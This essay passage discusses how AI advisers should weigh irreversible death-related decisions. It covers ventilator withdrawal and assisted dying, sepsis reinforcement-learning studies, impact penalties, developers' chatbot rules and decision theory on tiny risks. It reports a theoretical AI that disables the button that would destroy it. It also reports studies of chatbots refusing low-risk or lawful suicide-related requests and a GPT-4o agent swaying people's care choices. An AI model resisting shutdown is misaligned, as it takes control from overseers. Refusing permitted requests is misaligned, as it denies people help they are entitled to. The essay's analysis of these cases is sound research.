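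An AI system may also refuse an irreversible request that concerns itself. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the system usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end the help it gives them.

These results are mostly theoretical so far. In the only experiment, reported in the 2025 paper, a simulated robot in a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a simulated person's way. It succeeded in all five training runs without being told where the person wanted to go. This is some evidence that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but nothing in the grid was irreversible in the way death is.

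### Medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) propose a design for intensive care that starts with the treatments a system should avoid. They define a medical dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that lead to better results later. Under their rule, the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end or immediate death, the less often the system should choose it. If that probability is 80%, the system should choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

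To guarantee this, Fatemi and colleagues cap the probability of choosing each treatment at the patient's best chance of survival after it. This works when at least one treatment offers good odds. Suppose Joseph has a 1% chance of survival if treatment continues and none if it stops. The caps would be 1% for continuing and 0% for stopping. But the doctors must do one or the other, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%, and no policy can satisfy both caps. The 5% cap on death discussed earlier has the same problem.

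Fatemi and colleagues trained and tested the actual system on the past records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its 25 options were combinations of doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and removing a ventilator was not among them. The system also raised a red flag to warn doctors when a patient seemed to be approaching a dead-end. It did so when the estimated chance of death reached 25% and a second estimate put the chance of survival at 75% or less. Fatemi and colleagues caution doctors against reading a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

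The error figures support that caution. Fatemi and colleagues report that the system identified 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If those rates apply to the whole group, the system flagged about eight patients who died and about five who survived, so roughly four in ten of the patients it identified as beyond rescue lived, despite the low false-positive rate.

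The records also group together patients whom treatment could not save and patients whose treatment was stopped. "Death" in this study includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. A model trained on such cases may learn to classify a condition as hopeless partly because doctors usually stop treating it. Survival means discharge from intensive care, so a patient who left in a vegetative state would count as a success.

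For Margaret, the answer again depends on the time limit. If survival means being cured, she is already in a dead-end, and the method gives no basis for preferring any option. With a 30-day limit, an AI using the method would advise against the lethal drug.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a more cautious successor to the original method. It scores each treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, and developers can adjust the percentage. On another set of sepsis records, it gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original.

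A score based on the worst 10% of outcomes can give a useful early warning when doctors can still act, but it would be a poor guide to whether a patient is beyond help. If the only outcomes are death and survival, and the chance of death is at least 10%, then the worst 10% of outcomes are all deaths. In principle, a patient with a 90% chance of survival would get the same score as one who was certain to die. An adviser that treated the score as a forecast would conclude that the first patient had no chance of recovery.

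*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a related method to calculate which outcomes no treatment policy could avoid in a simplified model of sepsis care. The best policy gives only a 46.7% chance of surviving without severe organ dysfunction along the way, and the worst gives 29.9%. These limits apply to the model, and the paper disclaims any clinical conclusions.

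None of this work has produced a system ready for hospitals. Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use their method on its own to exclude patients from treatment, and had not tested it on data from a second hospital. Killian and colleagues were working with clinicians on real applications in 2023, but warned that they had not validated their method thoroughly enough for immediate use. A more general review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, says reinforcement learning models need testing on new patients before deployment in clinical care.

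### Penalties for irreversible change

A more general approach lets the system pursue its ordinary task but subtracts a penalty for side effects. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, a penalty that grows with the number of states that are harder to reach than they would be if the system had done nothing. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation, from 2020, penalizes an action according to how much it changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

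If the system removed Joseph's ventilator, relative reachability would penalise two losses. States in which he has recovered would go from barely reachable to unreachable, and this part of the penalty shrinks with *p*. States in which he is alive on the ventilator would also become unreachable, and that loss is just as large when he has no chance of recovery. The system weighs the penalty against the value of its task, and a developer could set the penalty's weight so low that it never prevented a withdrawal, or so high that it always did.

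The comparison with doing nothing matters even more, because it makes the penalty mostly favor whatever the hospital was already going to do. If nobody has planned to withdraw treatment, doing nothing leaves Joseph alive, so stopping treatment is a large change. If his doctors have already scheduled the withdrawal for Friday, doing nothing leads to his death on Friday, and the penalty for carrying out the plan is close to zero. Similarly, Margaret's death today is a large change if measured tomorrow, when she would otherwise be alive, but no change if measured in a year, when she would have died anyway.

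Attainable utility preservation might barely penalize Margaret's death. A hospital AI system could order scans and medicines just as well the day after she died, so its ability to achieve the chosen goals would barely change unless one of them involved her. Heitzig and Potham make a similar criticism of both penalties, which measure what an action rules out for the system and leave out what people can do.

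### Blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, in which a separate model checks each action before the AI system takes it and blocks the action if the probability of harm might exceed a set limit. Because the true probability is unknown, the model evaluates many explanations of the available data and gives the most weight to those that fit the data reasonably well and predict a high chance of harm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that could do this checking.

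The safeguard's effect in Joseph's case depends on what counts as harm. If harm means death within a month, the safeguard blocks both options, as the 5% cap on death does, and the ventilator stays on by default.

A developer could instead define harm as ending the life of someone who would otherwise have recovered. The probability of harm from stopping treatment is then *p*, and the safeguard becomes a limit on the chance of recovery. Suppose the limit is 2%, and none of 100 similar patients who received full treatment recovered. A best estimate of about 1% would allow the withdrawal. But a cautious check might block the withdrawal because it uses the highest recovery rate that fits the record reasonably well, which is about 3% by the rule of three. That figure would fall to 2% after about 150 such patients without a recovery. How long Joseph stayed on the ventilator could therefore depend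 on how many patients like him researchers had studied.

The safeguard would probably allow Margaret's request under the same definition, because her chance of recovery is close to zero, but it would block the request under the first definition. This kind of safeguard is the most adaptable of the designs because a developer can write the patient's own idea of recovery into the definition of harm. But someone still has to justify the limit, and caution about uncertain evidence always pushes towards more treatment unless prolonged suffering also counts as harm.

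### Should the system be certain of its objective?

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, including medical decision support, should not have a single fixed objective. The argument starts from results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people. Philosophers have shown that no complete ranking of such outcomes can satisfy a certain set of principles, each of which seems hard to reject. Together, the principles require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

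Eckersley proposes letting the system be unsure. It could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare, or it could assign a probability to each judgement, such as 70% that A is better than B. The conflict remains. If four principles form a circle, the system must give at least one of them a 25% or greater chance of being violated. But it no longer has to sacrifice the same principle every time.

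This would weaken a worst-state rule considerably. Suppose a system gives a 60% probability to the view that Joseph should stay on the ventilator and 40% to the view that he should not. Under one rule Eckersley suggests, the system takes the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks a human. If the margin were 30 percentage points, the system would ask, because the lead is only 20. The rule depends only on how likely each view is to be right, so a view on which death is infinitely bad gets no extra influence.

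Eckersley lists other things an undecided system could do, such as doing nothing, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, and admits that none is ideal. For both patients, doing nothing would have the same effect as refusing. Asking a human is better for Joseph, if that person can answer in time and doesn't simply defer to the system.

The argument is also less relevant to Margaret, because the theorems compare whole populations and she is choosing between two ways for her own life to end. She may have no difficulty ranking them. If a system were unsure how to compare a longer life with less suffering, its uncertainty would be a good reason to ask her, but not to doubt her answer.

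## How do present AI systems respond to questions about dying?

Margaret can already ask ChatGPT or Claude about assisted dying, without waiting for anyone to build the systems that Heitzig, Fatemi and others propose. Joseph's brother can ask either chatbot whether to agree to removing the ventilator. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make these chatbots, publish rules for such conversations. The rules concentrate on suicide, and someone who wants lawful help to die can sound much like someone in a suicidal crisis.

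### The developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. This rule has root-level authority, the highest of five levels, so no business or user can override it. The assistant should tell people that they are not alone and that help is available. It should also do this when the context strongly suggests that someone's life is at risk, even if that person has not mentioned suicide.

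The rule is an act prohibition because it makes no exception for terminal illness and does not mention prognosis. It covers Margaret's request if lawful assisted dying counts as enabling self-harm, which the rule's wording does not settle.

That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of the assistant's abilities. OpenAI announced no change to the self-harm rule for adults. OpenAI says the document describes what it is trying to optimise for, so a model's actual replies may differ.

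Other parts of the *Model Spec* would help Margaret. On medical and legal questions, the assistant should give information and leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. In conversations about mental health, it should avoid judgement and unrealistic reassurance, and never change the subject. A model that treated her question as a legal one could explain who qualifies for assisted dying where she lives, while a model that treated it as a sign of suicidal intent would offer a crisis line. Her chance of recovery would not affect either reply.

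OpenAI also has principles for models that take actions. Since September 2025, these have included minimising irreversible actions and preferring reversible ones. For Joseph, that favours leaving the ventilator on, but other reasons could outweigh it, since it is a preference rather than a prohibition.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using its models to promote, facilitate or glamorise suicide or self-harm, but the ban does not define suicide. Some assisted-dying laws address this. Oregon's, for example, states that a death under it is not a suicide. A model that followed the legal definition could help Margaret with her application, while one that followed the everyday meaning might refuse.

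A different clause applies to Joseph's case. Anyone who uses Anthropic's models to recommend starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment must have a qualified person review the recommendation before a patient relies on it or a hospital acts on it. They must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. The clause favours neither starting nor stopping treatment, so a recommendation about the ventilator would need review either way.

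Anthropic describes how it handles suicide risk in a separate protocol, which does not mention terminal illness or assisted dying. When automated systems detect signs of suicidal thoughts in a conversation with Claude, including a conversation about helping someone else, the app displays a banner with details of crisis services. The banner can appear alongside an answer, so Margaret might get an explanation of the law with a helpline number above it. She might find the number tactless, but she could ignore it.

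### Tests with questions about suicide

In 2025, Ryan McBain of the American research organisation RAND and colleagues tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to questions about suicide. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low- and High-Risk Suicide Questions* (2025) reports that they asked each chatbot 30 invented questions, 100 times each. Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had rated how risky it would be to answer each question, on a five-level scale from very low to very high.

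The chatbots did best on the suicide-related questions with the lowest and highest risk. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reports that chatbots that declined usually directed users to professionals, friends or a crisis line.

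The results in between were less consistent. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time. Gemini erred in the other direction and generally declined to answer even low-risk questions, according to a member of the research team in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). Gemini seems to have reacted to the topic more than to the danger of answering, so it could easily have refused someone asking about a lawful option too.

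The three models the researchers tested, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT three months before the results came out, and has since worked on this kind of conversation with more than 170 clinicians. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that, in expert evaluations, GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. That is a large improvement for people in crisis, but it does not show whether GPT-5 became more or less likely to turn away someone like Margaret.

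The same review describes a study by Lauderdale and colleagues that compared how chatbots and mental health professionals assessed veterans' risk of suicide. The chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran. A rule that ignored the probability of suicide would produce the same recommendations, but so would extreme caution by a model that could not estimate that probability well.

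### When people disclose suicidal thoughts

Asking for information about suicide is different from telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave about 3,200 social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or concerned self-harm to eight models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. Most are small models that developers can run on their own computers, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

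Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, Llama-3.1-8B 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%. The other five hardly ever refused. But a model that engages can still reply badly. Another AI model checked the replies for faults such as inattention to what the person had written or inaccurate information. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, it found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on which model replied.

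Goel and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the replies. In one, they gave the model labels describing the suicidal content of the post. On the Reddit posts, this cut Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. In the other, they gave the model instructions that clinicians had helped to write, on how to acknowledge distress, check whether the person was safe and suggest support. These instructions reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. Instructions on how to talk with terminally ill people about lawful choices might help similarly, but this would need testing separately.

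Goel and colleagues also investigated what causes the refusals. They identified the internal activity that accompanies a model's refusal of harmful requests in general, without using any examples about suicide. In Phi and Llama, this activity helped predict which posts the model would refuse, and further experiments suggested that it contributed to the refusals. These models may therefore turn away a person in distress through much the same mechanism that makes them refuse requests for dangerous instructions.

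### The opposite failure

In Andrew Hastie's account of September 2026, a chatbot replied "Congratulations!" to a terminally ill constituent. Fewer refusals would not have helped this person. The Queenslander does not name the chatbot, so its developer's rules and training are unknown. Another reported reply, "great to hear from you", is a stock greeting. The system may have identified the message as someone sharing news without taking account of what the news was.

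The constituent lives in Western Australia, where voluntary assisted dying is legal. A refusal or a bare hotline number would have been less grotesque than congratulations, but no more informative. A useful reply would have acknowledged the illness, explained the lawful process and asked why the person was considering it. Poorly controlled pain calls for different help than fear of being a burden, and a person with either may also have a settled wish to die.

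### Advice about treatment

Two studies tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions closer to Joseph's. OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to outside developers at the time.

Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, wrote 100 deliberately provocative questions, many of which assumed a stereotype about dying patients. They also wrote 84 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis. Three palliative care doctors graded the language models' answers and reported bias in 33% of their ratings for the provocative questions and 26% for the pairs. In the pairs, the most common fault was an answer that might lead a doctor to withhold care from one kind of patient.

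The doctors often disagreed, so the size of the problem is uncertain. At least one of them saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. This fault is very different from excessive caution about death, and the same adviser could have both. It could refuse to discuss Margaret's request and also be too ready to accept less treatment for a 90-year-old.

In the other study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 15 people aged 40 or over trained a GPT-4o agent to make cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) decisions on their behalf. They told it which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they made their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Afterwards, they said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

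That figure overstates how well the agent predicted participants' decisions. It had matched the participant's original decision in only 56 cases, about 75%. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* reports that in the other nine cases of agreement, the agent recommended the opposite and the participant then changed their mind. Some of these people may have thought more carefully as a result. But if an agent can change people's minds in nearly half of the cases where it differs from them, their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that it can predict what they want.

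GPT-4o's recommendations show that it was not following a rule that put preventing death first. It recommended CPR for 13 of the 15 participants when the illness was treatable, but for only six when they had weeks to live. Overall, it advised against CPR in 36 of the 75 cases. When it differed from a participant's first decision, it leaned towards treatment, recommending CPR in 13 of those 19 cases to someone who had declined it. The scenarios also varied in cost, dependence and family conflict, and the agent received each participant's previous answers, so the change cannot be attributed to prognosis alone.

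### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Joseph cannot train an agent now. Rid and Wendler suggested in 2014 that a statistical model could help patients like him by predicting their preferences from facts such as age and sex. One objection is that even an accurate prediction does not treat the patient as an individual. Even if 80% of men in their fifties would refuse long-term ventilation, Joseph may have had his own reasons to want it.

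The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues propose partly answers this objection, because it could consider Joseph's reasons if he ever wrote them down. Nobody could fully verify its predictions, but the same is true of human surrogates' predictions of patients' wishes, which are wrong in about a third of cases. For Joseph's brother, even a mediocre prediction might be better than nothing. He should treat it as evidence and ask what it is based on.

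A small chance of recovery makes it harder to predict what a patient would choose. Suppose Joseph once wrote that he would hate to live "hooked up to machines". A model could reasonably infer that he would refuse permanent ventilation, but it could infer much less about whether he would accept another month on a ventilator for a 5% chance of going home. That depends on his break-even probability, the chance of recovery below which he would rather stop, and few people write anything from which a model could estimate it. A predictor that returns only "treat" or "stop" also hides the threshold it has assumed. A more useful predictor would give a range, such as "he would probably continue above 10% and stop below 1%", and mark his choice in between as uncertain.

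### An AI test of capacity

A preference predictor tries to work out what someone would choose. Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner for assisted dying, has proposed a different use of AI, in which software would take over the psychiatrist's usual job of deciding whether a person has the mental capacity to make the decision. Nitschke designed the Sarco, a capsule in which people could end their lives without a doctor present.

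The chance of recovery would have no effect on this test's result, which is the opposite mistake from that of a worst-state rule about death. A healthy person with capacity would pass as easily as Margaret. Nitschke would not regard that as a mistake, because he holds that rational adults should be able to decide when to die, whatever their health. Anyone who thinks prognosis should matter would need to add a separate medical check.

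Even on Nitschke's view, the test would have to be very accurate. If 10% of applicants lacked capacity and the software wrongly passed 5% of them, one applicant in 200 would get access to the capsule by mistake, and nobody could correct the error afterwards. Capacity can also come and go with illness, medication or depression, so a single assessment might fall on an unusually good or bad day. Psychiatrists make mistakes too, but they can delay the decision, speak to the family and see the person again.

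### Do the refusals depend on the chance of recovery?

The evidence suggests that a chatbot that refused Margaret was more likely following a rule about suicide than judging that a small chance of recovery was worth waiting for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists self-harm and suicide among the aims of its safety work. The company also blocks some content automatically, and its *Helping people when they need it most* attributes failures to a classifier, a program that sorts content, underestimating how severe the content is. OpenAI adjusts the thresholds for blocking, but they apply to the severity of what appears in the conversation, not to anyone's odds of recovery.

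The test results fit this explanation. Gemini declined low-risk questions that involved no patient's prognosis, and Goel and colleagues traced some refusals to a general mechanism for rejecting harmful requests. GPT-4o often recommended letting a person die when the question was about CPR, which does not sound like suicide. The developers' rules contain nothing like the calculation of human power that would make Heitzig and Potham's system refuse.

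Hopeful words in a refusal also don't show that the model has estimated the chance of recovery. In OpenAI's sample reply to a suicidal user, the assistant says that the user deserves to feel hope, without knowing anything about their health. Margaret might read such a sentence as a claim that she could recover, even if the model made no estimate.

A researcher could test this by sending a chatbot the same request from Margaret many times and changing only her stated chance of recovery, say from 10% to 1% to zero. If the model weighs the odds, it should refuse less often as the chance falls. A probability-minimising rule based only on recovery would produce refusals at 10% and 1% but none at zero, while a prohibition would produce the same refusal rate throughout. With 100 runs of each version, as in McBain's study, the margin of error on each refusal rate would be at most about 10 percentage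 points, small enough to detect a large effect. Repeating the test with a request to stop ventilation would show whether the model distinguishes refusing treatment from assisted dying, as the court did in *Vacco*, or reacts to any mention of a wish to die.

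## May a very small chance be ignored, and when is it better to wait?

Suppose Joseph's hospital tells its AI adviser never to end the life of a patient who would have recovered. Nobody knows whether Joseph would recover, so the adviser has to work out whether a 1% chance of breaking the rule is enough to forbid removing his ventilator, and whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is enough.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

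Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, posed this problem with a skier who is about to cause several deaths. The only way to save the victims is to kill the skier. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person needs to know whether the skier is doing this on purpose, but cannot be sure.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to extend an absolute prohibition to uncertain cases and finds fault with all of them. One forbids any act that has any chance of violating the prohibition, which rules out almost everything. A person who must never break a promise could hardly act at all, because any act might break a promise they have forgotten. Under this rule, Joseph would stay on the ventilator for as long as recovery was possible, as he would under the probability-minimising rule.

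If the prohibition covers only acts that are certain to violate it, it rules out almost nothing. The adviser could recommend removing the ventilator from a patient with a 99% chance of recovery if the benefits to others were large enough.

The remaining possibility is a limit in between, such as 5%. But risks below the limit can add up to a risk above it. If two skiers threaten separate groups of people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent, the rule permits killing either one, whatever happens to the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule forbids killing both.

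### Treating tiny chances as zero

One fix is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which philosophers call discounting. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon observed that a healthy man of 56 has about a one in 10,000 chance of dying within the next day and does not worry about it. He concluded that people may ignore any chance that small.

Bradley Monton defends a modern version of the view that very small chances may be ignored in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), partly in response to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to be honest, a big enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Monton would count the chance as zero, so Pascal would keep the wallet.

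Under Buffon's cut-off, a 0.01% chance of recovery counts as none, so the hospital's rule no longer prevents the doctors from removing Joseph's ventilator, though it still does if his chance is 1%. It is hard to show that his chance is as low as 0.01%. By the rule of three, doctors could put the upper limit there only after about 30,000 similar patients had received full treatment and none had recovered.

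Ignoring the tiny chance of recovery could help Margaret only if the prohibition is limited to causing the deaths of patients who would have recovered. It makes no difference if the prohibition covers causing any death, because the lethal drug is almost certain to kill her.

### Rounding the expected harm

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a different fix, designed for AI systems. The system gives each possible breach of a duty a negative weight, multiplies that weight by the breach's probability, and adds up the results for each option. It then rounds the totals, chooses the option with the best rounded total, and uses ordinary expected value to break ties.

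Suppose that ending the life of one patient who would have recovered has a weight of −1, and that the system rounds expected weights to the nearest 0.01. At a 1% chance of recovery, removing Joseph's ventilator has an expected weight of −0.01 and continuing has a weight of 0, so the system continues. At a chance of one in 10,000, the expected weight of stopping is −0.0001, which rounds to 0. The options tie, and expected value favours stopping. For a single patient, rounding works much like ignoring any chance of recovery below 0.5%.

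Unlike discounting, rounding accounts for how severe the harm would be. If a software update has one chance in 10,000 of wrongly switching off a ventilator that a patient needs to recover, the expected weight of −0.0001 rounds to zero. If the same fault would switch off 500 such ventilators at once, the expected weight is −0.05 and the system rejects the update. Discounting at Buffon's cut-off would disregard the fault in both cases.

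Rounding also does better than discounting when every option carries a high risk. Suppose the system has a duty to prevent Joseph's death, and he can have one of two treatments. The first carries a 90% chance of death, and the second an 89.99% chance but far more pain. Neither risk is small enough to disregard, so a system that uses discounting must choose the more painful treatment. Rounding makes the risks equal, so the system can choose the less painful treatment, which has the higher expected value.

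If the duty is never to bring about a death, rounding does no more for Margaret than discounting does. Barrington's main argument for absolute constraints is also weaker in her case. Barrington argues that a system that wants to kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to be doing what people want. This is persuasive about mass killing, but where assisted dying is legal, Margaret and her legislature may both want her to have the option, so a system that helps her need not have the wrong goals.

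Developers could train an AI adviser by scoring the risks it takes instead of the results. Barrington describes a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Developers could penalise a system for prescribing it even when the patient survives, because the risk was unacceptable. This approach would suit an AI that advises on life support, because once Joseph's ventilator is off, nobody can find out whether he would have recovered.

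### Objections to both repairs

Any cut-off looks arbitrary. The mathematician Émile Borel put the limit for everyday human affairs at one in a million, a hundred times lower than Buffon's. If Joseph's chance were one in 100,000, it would be ignored under Buffon's limit but could override every other consideration under Borel's. Rounding has the same problem. In the example above, the verdict changes between a 0.49% and a 0.51% chance.

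Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, accepts that the cut-off may vary with the moral stakes and with pressure on time and resources. That is sensible, but it removes much of the reason for a separate cut-off. A cut-off that rises when treatment is more harmful and falls when recovery is worth more is close to the break-even probability that expected value already gives. Cibinel (2023) argues that varying the cut-off does not rescue discounting small chances in general, because any precise version still lets tiny chances of huge rewards dominate or produces circular preferences.

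Discounting also makes an adviser indifferent to easy precautions. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises this objection in general terms. Suppose a second look at Joseph's scan would cut the chance of wrongly withdrawing treatment from one in 20,000 to one in a million. Both chances are below Buffon's cut-off, so the adviser would have no reason to take the second look. Under rounding, the adviser treats both risks as zero when it applies the duty, but it can still prefer the smaller one when it compares expected values.

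Discounting small chances is also a problem because the answer can depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. Martin Smith imagines a pile of ten million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and a cut-off of one in five million, below which chances are ignored. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million and all ten are ignored. If each painkiller also counts separately, every outcome falls below the cut-off and there is nothing left to evaluate.

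Something similar could happen to Joseph. A model might list recovery in the first, second and third months as separate outcomes, each with a chance of 0.008%. Each chance is below Buffon's limit, but their total, 0.024%, is above it. The hospital could prevent this by defining recovery in advance and applying the cut-off to the total. The answer would then be consistent, although it would still depend on the definition.

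Martin Smith prefers to judge whether a risk is negligible by its abnormality, meaning how much explanation the outcome would need if it happened. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile would need no special explanation, so nobody may disregard that risk, however large the pile. If Joseph's scans showed that most of his brain had been destroyed, his recovery would need a lot of explanation, perhaps a mix-up of records. But if one in 10,000 patients like him recovers and nobody knows why, another recovery might not count as abnormal. The adviser could not then disregard that chance, so Smith's approach would not help with the small statistical chances that cause the problem.

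### Many small risks

If a hospital adviser disregards a 0.01% chance of recovery for each of 10,000 patients, the probability that at least one of them would have recovered is about 63%. The policy as a whole therefore breaks the limit, even though each withdrawal is permissible on its own.

Barrington suggests rounding probabilities more finely when a system has already taken some risk, so that it cannot split one large risk into many small ones. Huemer discusses a similar reply, in which a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need stronger evidence in its next case than a jury with no such history. In a hospital, this would keep Joseph on his ventilator because the adviser had recommended withdrawal for too many other patients that month, and it is hard to see why their cases should affect his.

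The limit could instead apply separately to each patient. Huemer objects that such a rule would let a soldier destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk, but would forbid an act with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. This is a serious objection to the rule as a general principle, but it matters less for an adviser that considers patients one at a time, because Joseph's treatment can depend on his own chances and wishes. The hospital would still need to monitor the total number of mistakes.

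Huemer's own solution is to give no consideration infinite weight. A consideration with finite weight *W* then counts as *pW* if it has probability *p* of applying. Expected value treats Joseph's chance of recovery in the same way, without a cut-off for small probabilities.

### The case for counting every chance

In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen sets out arguments on both sides of a more general debate about tiny chances of enormous benefits. In one example, the devil offers a person with a year to live ten happy years instead, at a 0.1% risk of immediate death. This looks like a good bargain. The devil then offers a hundred years for a similarly small extra risk, and so on. After about 50,000 such bargains, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving to enjoy an almost unimaginably long life.

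Each step seems reasonable, but few people would accept the final gamble in place of a certain year. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of three uncomfortable results. On a reckless theory, we should take the final gamble. On a timid theory, we should turn down one of the good bargains. Any other theory must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

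Joseph's decision does not depend on solving this puzzle, because he could not gain anything close to 10⁵⁰ years. If the most he could gain is worth 1,000 times the harm of failed treatment, his break-even probability is about 0.1%, so at a one in 10,000 chance of recovery, stopping already has the higher expected value. An adviser needs a special rule for tiny chances mainly if its developers have given one outcome unlimited weight.

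It would sometimes be wrong to ignore even a chance that small. If Joseph felt nothing, had never objected to life support and was using a ventilator that nobody else needed, *S* might be close to zero, and his break-even probability would then be too. A fixed cut-off would lead the adviser to recommend stopping life support even though stopping would achieve very little.

Zhao also defends expected value in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. This seems to fit an AI adviser that makes thousands of recommendations, but the gains and losses fall on different patients, and a good average does not help someone who suffers through a failed treatment. The argument works best when each patient's own values determine *V*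 and *S*.

### Kamisar and Williams on mistakes and future cures

Lawyers argued about small chances of recovery long before anyone proposed AI advisers. In 1957 the British legal scholar Glanville Williams supported voluntary euthanasia for incurable patients in *The Sanctity of Life and the Criminal Law*. The American law professor Yale Kamisar replied a year later. In a later version of that reply, *Euthanasia Legislation*, Kamisar (1969) explains that because someone of Williams's stature supported euthanasia, the reasons for banning it needed to be examined thoroughly.

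Kamisar (1958), in *Some Non-Religious Views against Proposed Mercy-Killing Legislation*, argued that doctors sometimes diagnose a fatal illness in people who do not have one, and that even when the diagnosis is right, a cure or better relief may arrive within the patient's remaining lifetime. Kamisar accepted that other practices also cause fatal mistakes, but thought the need for euthanasia was too small to justify such mistakes.

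Williams had already observed that a person can err as easily by doing nothing as by acting. In a 1958 rejoinder, he argued that the risk of error affected only a tiny fraction of patients and did not justify leaving the rest to die in pain against their wishes. He also thought that a new discovery was unlikely to save someone already close to death.

On future cures, Williams has the better argument in Margaret's case. Suppose a breakthrough against her cancer comes on average once in 50 years. The chance of one in the next three months is then about 0.5%. If a breakthrough has one chance in ten of reaching her in time and reversing the damage already done, her chance of benefiting is about 0.05%. Breakthroughs do sometimes come in time, as insulin did in 1922 for people who were dying of diabetes. But Margaret can take that possibility into account herself, and it gives someone who could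 live for years a stronger reason to wait.

Kamisar's point about diagnosis is harder to dismiss, because a misdiagnosis may already have happened and doctors can check for it. Some neuroendocrine tumours, for example, resemble ordinary pancreatic cancer but grow much more slowly. A second pathologist could examine Margaret's biopsy within days, which would address much of this concern without a ban. Williams is right that she may accept the remaining risk if she understands it, as patients do when they agree to dangerous surgery. This argument does not apply to Joseph, who cannot accept a risk for himself.

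Kamisar also answered the charge that a ban is cruel by distinguishing the law on the books from the law in action (Deigh, *Physician-assisted suicide and voluntary euthanasia*). Prosecutors and juries, he argued, could show mercy in hard cases while the prohibition stayed in place. This defence does not work for an AI adviser that applies the same prohibition every time, unless a human can overrule the adviser.

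### The value of waiting

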